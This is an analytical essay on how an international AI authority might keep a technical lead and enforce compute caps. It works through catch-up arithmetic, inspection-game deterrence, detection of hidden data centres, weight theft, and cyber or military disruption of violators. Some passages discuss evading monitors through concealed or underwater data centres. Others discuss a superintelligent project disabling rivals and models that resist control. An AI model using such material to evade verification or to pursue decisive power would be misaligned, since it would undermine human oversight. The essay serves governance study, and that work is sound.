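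International Monopoly is less specific about how the body would get ahead. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think it might not need much help if AI has strong economies of scale, meaning that the biggest developer can improve its AI at the lowest cost. In that case, the United States and the European Union might pool their resources and get so far ahead that even other great powers could not catch up. A single country or company could also gain such a lead. Emery‑Xu and colleagues treat that as a separate outcome, de facto hegemony, and consider it "perhaps not unlikely."

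### What could everyone else still build?

The 10²⁷ FLOP threshold in Intelsat for AGI is a thousand times the limit that Scher and colleagues want. But it is only about twice the size of the largest training runs of 2025, such as Grok 4's, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In 2024 Belfield expected runs above 10²⁷ FLOP around 2028, and the 2025 figure suggests that companies could get there sooner. Outsiders could still legally train very capable models below the threshold, so the project has to stay ahead of a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. If its first run used 10²⁸ FLOP, it would have a tenfold advantage in compute.

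The draft treaty is also less strict than a complete ban. A member could train above the threshold if the project approved and could check that the new model could not do much of the work of AI research. The rule is mainly meant to stop an intelligence explosion from starting outside the project. Countries that don't join the project but stay below the threshold would still be "in good standing" and receive a share of the benefits.

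Hausenloy and colleagues give no number for their threshold, but it would apply to every developer outside the consortium. They expect most AI companies to continue unaffected, because systems for narrow tasks such as reading medical scans or spotting fraud would be too small to reach the threshold.

Under Belfield's proposal, the partnership would get priority in buying the newest chips at first, and perhaps eventually exclusive rights to them for a set period. Private developers could join the partnership, build on its models, or train smaller ones of their own. Because the proposal wouldn't ban anyone from training a large model, it avoids an argument about what counts as a forbidden run, but a developer with enough older chips could still attempt a large run.

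International Monopoly, like the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, would regulate the inputs, so inspectors would not have to judge what a data centre was computing. Emery‑Xu and colleagues consider this the option's main attraction, because great powers have never welcomed invasive inspection. Many different parties could still handle code and data analysis, as long as nobody could build the most powerful AI without the body.

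### Who would stop a violator?

Under MAGIC, member governments would require companies that rent out computing power to refuse training runs above the threshold. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would be easy because those companies already track how much their customers use. The requirement would work for a start-up that rents its chips, but it would have done nothing about the data centre disguised as a weather station, where a government was using its own machines. For such cases, the consortium's members would restrict exports of chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the terms. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they do not set out the specific rules a ban would need.

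Forethought's penalty is exclusion from trade in AI and its products. Belfield's partnership would keep China and other adversaries behind by continuing existing chip restrictions. These measures work through suppliers, so they would be slow to affect a country that already has its chips.

Only Emery‑Xu and colleagues suggest that "the sheer magnitude of the international community's headstart" could deter rogue developers without any threat of punishment. A rival would have to spend an enormous sum and would still come second, so it might decide not to try. If every potential rival made the same calculation, no one would need to enforce the monopoly.

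This could work on a company that wants profits or a state that wants to be first. It is much less convincing for a government that fears the authority and might want its own AI even if it was second best. It fails against a group that needs only a moderately capable model, for instance to design a biological weapon, because the group wouldn't care how far ahead anyone else was. The paper acknowledges this in a note, which says that some form of global verification would then be necessary.

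### How far behind are the others now?

The first atomic tests by the five original nuclear powers took place in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Shulman and Armstrong cite these dates as evidence that one government might reach an intelligence explosion months or years before its rivals. They point out that the Soviet Union was second partly because it had spies in the Manhattan Project, and it still tested four years after the United States.

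The gaps in AI are much shorter. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the most advanced models by about four months. No agreement can recall weights once a developer has released them, so on the first day of a treaty every country would already have AI about four months behind the best.

An authority's lead could be longer than four months. Developers of open models have been able to buy or rent large numbers of chips and read a good deal of published research, and an authority that controlled the chip supply could take much of that away. Tests may also make the followers look closer than they would be in difficult practical work. Still, four months is a sensible starting estimate for the lead of an authority that took over the best existing models and had no other advantage.

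Whether four months is enough depends on how fast AI is improving. At ordinary speeds, Shulman and Armstrong argue, a country that is slightly behind in military AI can protect itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. During an intelligence explosion, the same few months could leave it many generations of technology behind. They thought a lead of many generations was far more likely than a lead of one to let a country safely disarm a nuclear rival. A short lead could therefore be decisive, but only if progress accelerates sharply while the authority is ahead. If the violator reaches that acceleration first, it would gain the advantage instead.

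### What happens if the authority stops?

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP. The authority trains one model at the cap, using the best methods of the day, and then makes no further improvements. An outsider has only enough compute for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundredth of the cap, and its first model is much worse.

But researchers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less compute. Estimates of this gain in algorithmic efficiency are very uncertain, ranging from about threefold to sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues cite a tenfold fall in cost every two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. Emery‑Xu and colleagues mention research on computer vision in which the compute needed halved every six months, a fourfold gain each year.

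At threefold a year, the outsider's run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be worth 3 × 10²⁵ at the old level of efficiency after one year, 9 × 10²⁵ after two, and about 8 × 10²⁶ after four. It would reach the capped level a little later. If the gain is a factor of g each year, the outsider catches up after t years, when gᵗ = 100. That gives:

t = ln 100 / ln g

The answer is about 4.2 years at threefold a year and 2.6 years at sixfold. The same formula works for smaller gaps.

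| Outsider's compute, as a share of the cap | Years to catch up at 3x a year | Years to catch up at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| One tenth | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| One third | 1.0 | 0.6 |

This calculation assumes that the outsider's chip supply never grows, that the outsider learns of every improvement in methods as soon as anyone makes it, and that the improvements work as well in small runs as in large ones. It also assumes that the outsider has no stolen weights and doesn't build on anyone else's model. It treats ability as depending only on compute and the efficiency of the methods, and leaves out the time the final run takes.

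Some of these assumptions make the outsider too fast. If large companies had to stop their biggest experiments, the whole field might improve more slowly, and researchers might keep the best new methods secret. Other assumptions make it too slow, because the outsider could start from an open model already close to the capped level and could also run its chips for longer. If it had a hundredth of the authority's chips but trained for ten months where the authority had trained for one, the gap in compute would shrink from a hundredfold to tenfold. The table then gives 2.1 or 1.3 years, plus the longer training time.

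More chips would also help a rival catch up. Belfield projects a ten-thousandfold increase in training compute between GPT-4 and 2030, or about 3.2 times a year over eight years. A rival that matched that pace and also gained threefold a year from better methods would close a tenfold gap in about a year. If better methods gave it sixfold a year, it would need about nine months. Intelsat for AGI's training runs might be ten times larger than anyone else's. If the project paused after such a run, a well-supplied rival would catch up within roughly a year. A run only three times larger would give the project a lead of about half a year or less. That may be enough for the pauses of a few months that MacAskill has in mind, but it is a short lead for enforcing a treaty that has to last for decades.

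The outsider in this example never breaks the rules, which is the most awkward part for the agreement. It stays at a hundredth of the legal compute limit throughout and still ends up with a model as good as the authority's, so the level of ability that people can legally reach can rise even while the cap on compute stays the same.

Hausenloy and colleagues saw this problem and would lower MAGIC's threshold as methods improved. Forethought would also let its project change the threshold. To hold ability at the level that 10²⁷ FLOP makes possible at the start, the cap would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after four years if methods improved threefold a year. If they improved sixfold a year, it would have to fall below 10²⁴, which is stricter than the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues. Each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under the rules and give inspectors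 more machines to find. Nobody knows how far the cap would eventually have to fall. Emery‑Xu and colleagues say that whether consumer electronics could ever train a transformative model depends on physical and mathematical limits that are still unknown.

### What happens if the authority keeps going?

The outsider would not catch up if the authority still trained with no more than 10²⁷ FLOP but retrained its model whenever it learned of a better method. If both become three times more efficient each year, the outsider reaches the authority's starting level after 4.2 years, but by then the authority is also a hundred times more efficient. The outsider stays 4.2 years behind for as long as both improve at that rate. If both improve sixfold a year, it stays 2.6 years behind.

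The authority could do better than this by not sharing its discoveries. Emery‑Xu and colleagues suggest that it might keep its training techniques secret, and Hausenloy and colleagues would vet MAGIC's research before sharing it even with scientists from member countries. They worry that if a method let MAGIC get the same ability from a smaller and safer model, others could use it to make the largest existing models much more powerful. If secrecy limited the outsider to a twofold gain each year while the authority gained threefold, a hundredfold gap would grow to about 340-fold after three years.

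The authority could also lose its lead while still advancing. If both sides knew the same methods but the outsider expanded its compute by 50% each year, the gap would shrink steadily and disappear after about eleven years. To keep its lead, the authority would have to buy more chips too, which a strict cap would not allow unless the agreement exempted the authority. That is a reason to exempt it, but continuing to build more powerful AI brings back some of the danger the agreement was supposed to remove.

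A cap that applies equally to everyone may even make competition worse. Emery‑Xu and colleagues argue that if AI favours the largest developer, the others would normally fall further behind and have less reason to cut corners. By keeping them close together, a cap could maximise the number of competitors just short of a major advance, each tempted to cheat. The argument depends on economies of scale that may not last, and a four-month gap between open models and the best ones gives it little support so far. But it fits a frozen authority fairly well, because more countries would come within reach of the authority's level each year.

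MAGIC is the most likely of these bodies to lose its lead because its scientists are supposed to stop when they can't prove that a model is safe. To stay ahead during a long stop, it would have to lower the threshold quickly and get nearly every country to obey. Belfield's partnership and Intelsat for AGI both plan to keep building, so they are more likely to stay ahead, as long as their members keep paying and their committees don't slow them down. Forethought lists bureaucracy among the main dangers of an international project for this reason, and Belfield admits that the F-35 programme became notorious for delays and rising costs.

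### Chips and stolen weights

According to the catch-up formula, cutting an outsider's compute to a tenth extends an authority's lead over it by about 2.1 years at a catch-up rate of threefold a year, or 1.3 years at sixfold. Cutting it to a tenth again adds the same amount. Chip restrictions can therefore extend a lead by several years, but they can't make it permanent if the authority has stopped advancing.

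Chips are also unusually easy to restrict because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide. Belfield compared this with the goods controlled to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which each have between 6 and 59. He also judged in 2024 that China had been trying for decades, without success, to build a complete supply chain of its own. If it succeeded, it could grow at its own pace, and an authority without China as a member would lose its best means of slowing the strongest outsider. Belfield warned that big improvements in algorithms, or in training across many separate sites, would also weaken his proposals.

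A country that steals the weights of the authority's best model has the same model that day, rather than 4.2 years or even four months later. Belfield used a security scale developed at the research organisation RAND, which runs from level 1 to level 5. A company at level 3 could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but it would need level 4 or 5 to defend against a determined state. In September 2024 no AI company had reached level 3.

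An authority would need far better security. Hausenloy and colleagues would cut MAGIC's computers off from the internet, divide its scientists into groups that know only their own part of the work, and monitor how they live. Belfield would have the American security services protect the partnership's data centres in the United States. He expects staff to dislike the windowless rooms, travel restrictions and questions about their private lives, and expects research to slow as a result, which would reduce the lead.

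Another weakness of joint projects is that each participating country brings more people who could leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a German refugee with British citizenship. But some of the Soviet spies were American, so a purely national project would not have been safe either.

Anyone who stole the authority's model would still need a large number of chips to run many copies of it, and might not know how to train its successor. An authority already working on that successor could regain its lead within months. But if the authority had stopped at a cap, it would have no newer model, and a single theft could end its lead permanently.

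## How could a lead in AI make states comply?

A government thinking of breaking an AI agreement will compare what it would gain by succeeding with what it would lose by failing. Call the gain G and the loss S, and measure both against the government's position if it kept complying. Let p be the probability that the authority catches the breach and stops it in time. The government can then expect to gain (1 − p) × G and lose p × S, so a breach is a bad bet when

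p × S > (1 − p) × G

which is the same as

p > G / (G + S)

Suppose the government would gain 100 units of value from a successful breach and lose 50 from a failed one. To deter the breach, the authority needs a more than 67% chance of stopping it. If the government would gain 1,000 from success, the authority needs a more than 95% chance.

| Gain from success (G) | Chance needed if failure costs 50 | Chance needed if failure costs 500 |
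|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 2% |
| 100 | 67% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 67% |

If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, the bottom row applies. The authority would then have to catch nearly every violator or threaten an enormous penalty.

Mathematicians call this kind of problem an inspection game. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned early studies of such games in the 1960s. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for arms control and then adds false alarms. If the authority accuses an innocent state with probability α, and the accused state loses F, complying becomes less attractive, so the required probability rises to (G + αF) / (G + S). With a gain of 100, a penalty of 50 and a one-in-four chance of a false accusation that causes a loss of 40, the required probability rises from 67% to 73%.

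Avenhaus also shows why an inspector should not be free to skip inspections. When every state complies, inspections produce only false alarms, so the inspector is tempted to stop, which makes cheating worthwhile again. In his model, the inspector avoids this by announcing a policy in advance and committing to it.

Real governments don't know these numbers, and some leaders will gamble even when the odds are bad. The condition still helps show how a lead in AI might make states comply, by raising p, raising S or lowering G.

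### Catching a breach in time

Detection adds to p only if it comes early enough. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, another paper on inspection games, uses the term "critical time" for the longest delay that still lets an agreement meet its purpose. Daley (2026) applies the idea to AI in *Proving the Negative*, arguing that monitors get information but no warning if they find a forbidden training run only after the violator has finished and copied the model.

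In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how much monitoring this might take. In the main example, two countries pause AI development while one is six months ahead. If the country behind secretly restarts, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If the leader finds out before then, it restarts too, and both are back in the race they had wanted to avoid. Gan values complying at 2.5, a successful breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. The gain from a successful breakout (G) is therefore 0.7 and the loss from being caught (S) is 1.5, so the leader needs about a 32% chance of finding out in time to deter a restart.

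Iklé thought a violator would lose nothing from a return to the old position. In Gan's example, the violator would lose more from that return than it would gain from a breakout, because both countries much prefer the agreement to the race. Fairly weak monitoring, which would take 31 months on average to discover a breach, is then enough to deter cheating. But it deters only a government that weighs the odds correctly. One that cheats anyway would succeed 68% of the time, and if a single success could be disastrous, the other states would want much better odds. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says there is no evidence to guide the choice of the most important ones.

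In the same model, monitoring has to improve as the pause goes on, because both countries keep installing chips and a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The country behind would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year and 5.7 if it started after two. After two years, monitoring has to be about twice as intensive as at the start. In Gan's example, it stops being worth its cost to the two countries after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the 19 months to nearly 32, while a two-month delay in acting on a discovery shortens them to 11.

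An authority with very good AI might make monitoring cheaper, and one with its own means of enforcement might act sooner. Some evidence on monitoring is encouraging. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre built an AI tool that sorts surveillance video from nuclear sites. According to the centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the tool cuts the number of events people have to review by 98% and still picks out everything that matters, though that is the developer's own account. The IAEA uses machine learning on satellite images and scientific publications to check whether states have declared all their nuclear activities. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a summary from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes this work and warns that people could also use AI to fake satellite images.

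Neither agency leads the world in AI, and neither job requires such a lead. These tools show that AI can save inspectors time, but not that an authority with better AI than everyone else would catch violators who now escape detection.

That is especially doubtful for hidden data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for them with satellite and infrared images, news reports, social media posts and the records of companies that supply data-centre equipment. An advanced AI could presumably compare these sources much faster than human analysts. But it can't analyse evidence that nobody has collected, and according to the paper, such methods will probably struggle to find data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden.

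Even in the United States, where much information is public, outside researchers have incomplete information about data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because permits and company publications are not enough. Epoch AI, which maps American data centres, said it may miss many that use less than 100 megawatts, which could add up to a significant amount of compute. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch also said that a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who is using the computers inside. The inspectors in the weather-station example had the same difficulty.

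Hiding a forbidden training run slows it down, even if the run is never detected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that verification and enforcement should aim to make such a run take more than 100 times as long, so that a two-month run would take over 16 years.

A lead seems more useful when inspectors have the evidence but don't understand it. Baruch wanted his Authority to be at the front of atomic research for this reason. Suppose a country discovers a way to train a dangerous model with a hundredth of the usual compute. Its training runs stay well under the legal limit, and inspectors who only count chips find nothing wrong. An authority doing its own frontier research might already have discovered the method, and would then know what to look for in the country's code and records.

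The authority would also know when to change the rules. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines an "enforcement breaking point" as the level of compute at which a particular control stops working. For instance, a rule that depends on spotting large data centres fails once a dangerous model needs only a small one. An authority that knew how little compute the best methods required could see which of its controls would fail next. Daley points out that developers can also give a finished model new abilities without another training run, by letting it reason for longer, so the authority would need to track these gains too.

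This is plausible, but nobody has tried it, because no inspectorate has ever had the best AI. It would also require very good staff. Wasil and colleagues, like Lilienthal's board, think a purpose beyond policing may help attract such staff.

Better monitoring can also lead states to allow less of it. Daley worries that a capable AI could use routine compliance records to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, where a country's computing is weakest and how quickly it could mobilise. A government would have to assume its records were being used this way and would hand over less data. That would leave more doubt about whether it was complying, which opponents of the agreement in other countries would use to demand more access.

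In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections. An authority with a large lead in AI could learn more from a state's records than anyone else could, so states would have more reason to withhold them. Daley proposes monitoring systems that reveal only whether a state is complying, but says it is conjecture whether they could work against a determined government.

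### Cutting off a violator

Penalties that depend on a lead take away something that only the authority can provide. In Forethought's Intelsat for AGI, for example, a country outside the project is "in good standing" if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission, and has not carried out cyber attacks or other aggression against members. A country in good standing can buy access to the project's models and trade in products that AI has developed. It also gets a share of the profits, a fair share of resources that AI makes newly valuable, and a promise that the project will not use AI to violate its sovereignty.

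A country that breaks the terms loses all of these benefits. If the draft is taken literally, they include the promise about sovereignty, which would make the penalty far more threatening than a trade embargo.

Losing a share of the profits would, on its own, deter few governments. Forethought reserves 10% of the equity for countries in good standing, dividing half of that equally among them and half by population. Suppose the project makes $1 trillion a year and 190 countries qualify. A country with 1% of their combined population would receive about $260 million from the equal half and $500 million from the other. That would be useful to a poor country, but it would hardly persuade an ambitious one to give up superintelligence.

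Access to the models could be worth much more, and the authority could end it within hours, whereas a ban on chip sales takes years to have its full effect. If a country's hospitals, banks and factories relied on the project's AI, losing it would cause serious disruption. The severity would depend on the size of the lead, because the country would switch to the best AI it could get elsewhere. If open models were only four months behind, many users might hardly notice. If they were several years behind and AI had been improving quickly, the loss could be severe.

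The main weakness of this penalty is that it does little to a self-sufficient violator. A large country with its own chips, models and market could continue without the authority's help, and such a country is also the most likely to succeed in a breakout. Even a dependent government might accept two months of economic trouble if it expected to have a superior model by the end.

Cutting off a country completely also leaves the authority with little else to withhold. Daley recommends graduated consequences, such as closer inspections and then a suspension of market access, which would give a government some reason to stop a violation partway. The authority also has to let a country regain access once it complies, since a country that expects permanent exclusion gains nothing by shutting down its training run.

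The authority's own members could also block the penalty. Forethought's plan requires two-thirds of the votes to decide that a non-member is no longer in good standing, and the same for enforcement in general. With 52% of the votes, the United States could block either, and so protect itself or any country it chose from punishment.

### Disrupting the violator's project

None of this would necessarily stop the training run in the weather station before it finished, so an authority with much better AI might try to interfere with the computers. Success would raise p as well as S, since the violator would lose the model along with the time and money it had spent. Even a delay could help. If the run had two months left and diplomats needed three to reach a settlement, a six-week interruption would give them enough time.

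In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, and several AI developers published findings on AI hacking. Attacks on simulated networks are an important part of this evidence. A model that gets through such a network can find weaknesses and combine them into a longer attack, which is a good reason to expect AI to make hacking faster and cheaper.

Stopping a state's AI programme would be a much bigger task than attacking a simulated network. The designers of a simulation normally include a way to reach the target, and they may leave out human defenders. A government hiding a training run would have security staff, its own AI and probably backup copies of its work, and it could disconnect the data centre from the internet. The authority might know little about what was inside, and it would have to keep the run from restarting after the first interruption.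 A useful test of this kind of campaign would have to last for weeks, against defenders who could repair the damage and try again.

The lead might also help less in a cyber attack than expected. Defenders can use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses, and they know their systems better than an attacker does. Once the authority has exploited a weakness, the victim and everyone else can repair it, so an attack on a small violator might make a later one on a large violator less likely to work. The authority would also have to trust its AI systems to attack only the intended target and not, for example, a nearby hospital's power supply.

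The enforcing body cannot disrupt a violator while it stays hidden, and disruption comes too late once the violator has finished and copied its model.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a more extreme case, in which the first project to build superintelligence might be able to prevent others from doing so through sabotage, persuasion or force. The note describes this as speculative. The scenario assumes a very large intelligence explosion, and present evidence about hacking is of little use in predicting whether one will happen.

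### Military superiority

The authority could also threaten to destroy the data centre. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal that countries be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". An airstrike requires an air force and a target, but not the world's best AI. Unless the authority had its own forces, a member state would have to carry out the attack, as the United States would have had to under the Baruch Plan.

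A lead in AI could make military force more effective by speeding up weapons research. In a hypothetical scenario from an OpenAI paper on international security, AI has made research into undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, and by 2040 the technology is far beyond anything navies now plan for. Submarines are valuable as nuclear weapons carriers because they are hard to find, so a country with much better sensors could threaten an important part of its rival's deterrent. The scenario suggests how a lead in software might become a military advantage, and how long that might take, since the country would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea.

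Forethought goes further and suggests that a project with superintelligence might quickly build an army or disarm every other military power without bloodshed. An authority with less power than this would be in great danger if it confronted a nuclear-armed violator. Even if the authority can destroy nine out of ten of the country's nuclear weapons, the country can still retaliate with the rest. The country may also fire first if it thinks an attack is coming. Military superiority is therefore most useful against states without nuclear weapons, unless the lead is so large that retaliation is impossible.

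Weaker states can retaliate in other ways. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) recounts that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. Iran launched the drones in response to the military campaign Operation Epic Fury. An authority that depended on a few enormous data centres would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack, and losing one could reduce the lead it used to enforce the agreement.

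Force can also make later inspections harder. After attacks on Iran in June 2025, the IAEA had to cancel a verification visit to an enrichment plant. In February 2026, the Iranian government told the agency that normal inspections had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of the attacks and continuing threats (IAEA 2026). The agency was using commercial satellite images to watch vehicles at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan.

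An attack can therefore raise S while reducing p. Suppose a breach is worth 100 to a government, the penalty is 50, and the authority has a 70% chance of stopping it. The government complies, because 70% is just above the required 67%. After an airstrike on another country, the government expects a penalty of 100 if it is stopped, so the required chance falls to 50%. But the strike also persuades it to expel the inspectors, and the authority's chance of stopping a breach drops to 40%. The government now has a reason to cheat, even though the penalty has doubled.

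### Making a breach less worthwhile

It may be easier to reduce what a violator would gain. Much of a forbidden model's value would come from what its owner could do to other countries, so better defences would reduce that value. An authority with the best AI could help states find flaws in their software before a violator did, detect new diseases earlier and protect their power grids. If it did this well enough, a country that secretly built a powerful hacking model would have few places left to use it.

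There is little direct evidence that defence would keep up with attacks. It has to work in thousands of badly maintained systems, while an attacker needs only one that is still vulnerable. The authority's help could also reveal its methods to the states it was helping. Better defences would not remove states' other reasons for wanting a better model, such as faster economic growth or protection from the authority itself.

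Sharing the benefits of AI would deal with some of those reasons. A country that can already buy cheap access to excellent AI has less to gain from building its own. Wasil and colleagues found that existing agreements work partly this way, with the IAEA supporting peaceful nuclear energy and the OPCW supporting peaceful chemistry. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also raises the possibility of joint AI research, which would let members pool money and talent. Few countries could afford a frontier project alone, so most would gain more from a share in a joint one than they could expect to gain by cheating.

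Sharing strengthens the good-standing penalty: the more a country depends on the authority's AI, the more it loses when the authority cuts it off, which raises S. But the same dependence makes an independent supply more valuable, which raises G. A government might start a secret programme precisely to avoid depending on AI that the authority could cut off.

Forethought's promise to respect the sovereignty of countries in good standing is partly a response to this fear. Forethought expects that outsiders who thought the project might become a world government would be more likely to steal its models, take risks with safety or attack its facilities, so it wants to give them large benefits and believable assurances about their independence. But a promise that lapses when the authority declares a country in breach may not reassure them enough.

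The authority could also reduce G by being ready to outpace any violator. If it can quickly build something better than the forbidden model, the violator's advantage is brief. In one version of Gan's example, the follower starts cheating on the first day of a three-year pause, and the leader does nothing until the pause ends. By then the follower has passed the level at which the leader stopped. But at the same level of ability, the follower's research runs at only about 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and, less than four months later, still becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

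The follower gains nothing by cheating if all that matters is who gets there first, but the gain might be very large if it could use a temporary lead to do something decisive, such as disabling the leader's data centres. The leader's advantage in research also has to be substantial. Gan calculates that a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months rather than 12, even if it still started six months behind, and that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

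The design of the agreement affects how quickly others could respond to a defection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses which kind of agreement would least increase the first defector's chance of winning the race. If an agreement only verifies what countries do with their chips, any of them could suddenly leave, but the first to do so may gain less than under other agreements, presumably because the others still have their chips and can restart at once. An authority with spare computing capacity and a model already in preparation could also respond quickly.

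Outpacing, like deterrence by a large headstart, does not work against a violator that needs only a moderately capable model. It also requires the enforcing body to be able to advance quickly at any time, which conflicts with the purpose of an agreement to slow AI down.

The value of G also depends on what governments believe about superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that racing to build it is self-defeating because it risks both war and losing control of the AI. If that is right, a rational government would prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the others to do the same, and the agreement would probably need little enforcement. Gan assumes the opposite, that a country always does better by breaking out if nobody responds. In that case the agreement would probably need much more enforcement.

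A frontier authority would be the first to see how the most advanced models behave, and if they resisted control, it could show other governments the evidence. A government that accepted the evidence would see less to gain from a secret AI programme. But the authority benefits when everyone else stays behind, so a suspicious government might dismiss its warnings as propaganda.

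## Would states believe the threats and accept the authority?

An authority strong enough to stop a great power from training a forbidden model could probably force it to do other things, such as change its laws or give up territory. Even if the authority's founders don't want that, a government deciding whether to join has to consider who will run the authority in twenty years and how far ahead its AI will be by then.

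### A promise that weakens with time

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides can see a bargain they would prefer to a fight, but one of them will later be strong enough to break it and can't prove today that it won't.

Suppose a state could fight now and, after subtracting its losses from the war, end up with benefits worth 40 a year. The authority offers it 45 a year to join instead. But the authority's lead is growing, so from the second year the state could get only 10 a year by fighting. The authority could then cut its offer to 10, because the state would have no better choice. Over ten years, the state would get 400 by fighting now and 135 by joining. Even if the authority gave it 100 in the first year, the state would get only 190 by joining.

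The problem is much milder if the balance of power shifts slowly. If fighting would still bring 38 a year from the second year on, a first-year payment of 60 would make joining the better choice. A fast-growing lead is therefore the hardest kind for other states to accept, even though it would help the authority most with enforcement.

"Fighting" in this example could also mean staying out and racing, or sabotaging the authority's data centres. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, collect essays on such dangers. In one of them, the strategist Karl Mueller treats preventive attack as the most relevant route from an AI race to war. A government might strike because it expects a rival to pull far ahead, and the leader might strike to keep its advantage. (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal for deterrence through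 threats of sabotage, starts from the same fear.)

Mueller doesn't think such an attack is inevitable. Leaders usually avoid wars they know are very risky, and China might be content to let American companies go first and then copy them. He worries more about small or secret attacks, which seem to carry little risk but can grow into a larger conflict. He also stresses that leaders act on what they believe. An authority that couldn't disarm a nuclear power could still provoke an attack if that power's government thought the authority was about to gain the ability.

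### How much inspection is too much?

Even a state that trusted the authority's intentions today would have to let the authority's inspectors in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse inspections because the inspectors would learn too much. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, although rivals could often have negotiated the same outcome without paying for the weapons. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why they didn't, because a state can make cheating visible by opening its territory to inspectors.

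The model has two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. In each round, the monitoring state either takes costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers a way to divide whatever they dispute. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still invest secretly in new arms, though the investment may fail in that round. The monitoring state then receives a signal that sometimes misses cheating but never gives a false alarm. Inspectors make the signal more reliable, but they may also bring back information that would help the monitoring state win a war.

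With the letters changed slightly, the state will not cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]R ≥ δλT − k

Here τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt to arm in a given round, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that round. R is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance, T is how much better off the state would be armed than punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts what happens in the next round. The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

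Suppose R is 10, T is 50, k is 0.5 and δ is 0.99, all invented values. If an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding in each round, the monitor needs about a 39% chance of detecting it in that round. If faster technology raises the chance of success to 20%, the monitor needs about a 94% chance of detecting it.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets a maximum, because with too much access the monitoring state would learn enough to gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal. If the maximum in this example were 60%, an agreement would be possible with the slower technology but not with the faster one.

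In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always reach a deal, however decisive the forbidden weapon was. With near-perfect monitoring, neither side would be worse off militarily than without a deal, and both would save the cost of racing. So fast AI progress would not by itself rule out an agreement.

In practice, inspections usually reveal more than whether a state is complying. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could track, but not armies or aircraft, which would have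 required inspectors. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. These are interpretations of a few selected cases, and the United States had other grounds for distrusting Iraq, since Saddam planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. But the same difficulty appears across very different periods and weapons.

A large lead in AI would affect both limits. The authority might need less access than an ordinary inspectorate to detect cheating, but states would also have reason to give it less. We can't tell from the model which effect would be larger.

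### Data centres and model weights

Some kinds of AI inspection would expose far more than others. Daley places large training clusters between two older cases, missile silos and fermenters. Silos are big, fixed in place and obviously military. A fermenter might make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. A training cluster is large and uses a great deal of power, like an industrial plant, but the same chips may be used for commercial products one day and military intelligence the next.

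| What inspectors examine | What they learn about compliance | What else they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power supply, from outside | Whether a large data centre probably exists | Little that a rival's satellites could not show |
| Chip inventories and connections | Whether a large training run is possible | How quickly the country could mobilise its computing |
| Records of chip use and network traffic | Whether a large run took place | Which sites do military work, and how a laboratory trains its models |
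| Code and model weights | What the model can do | How to build or copy the model |

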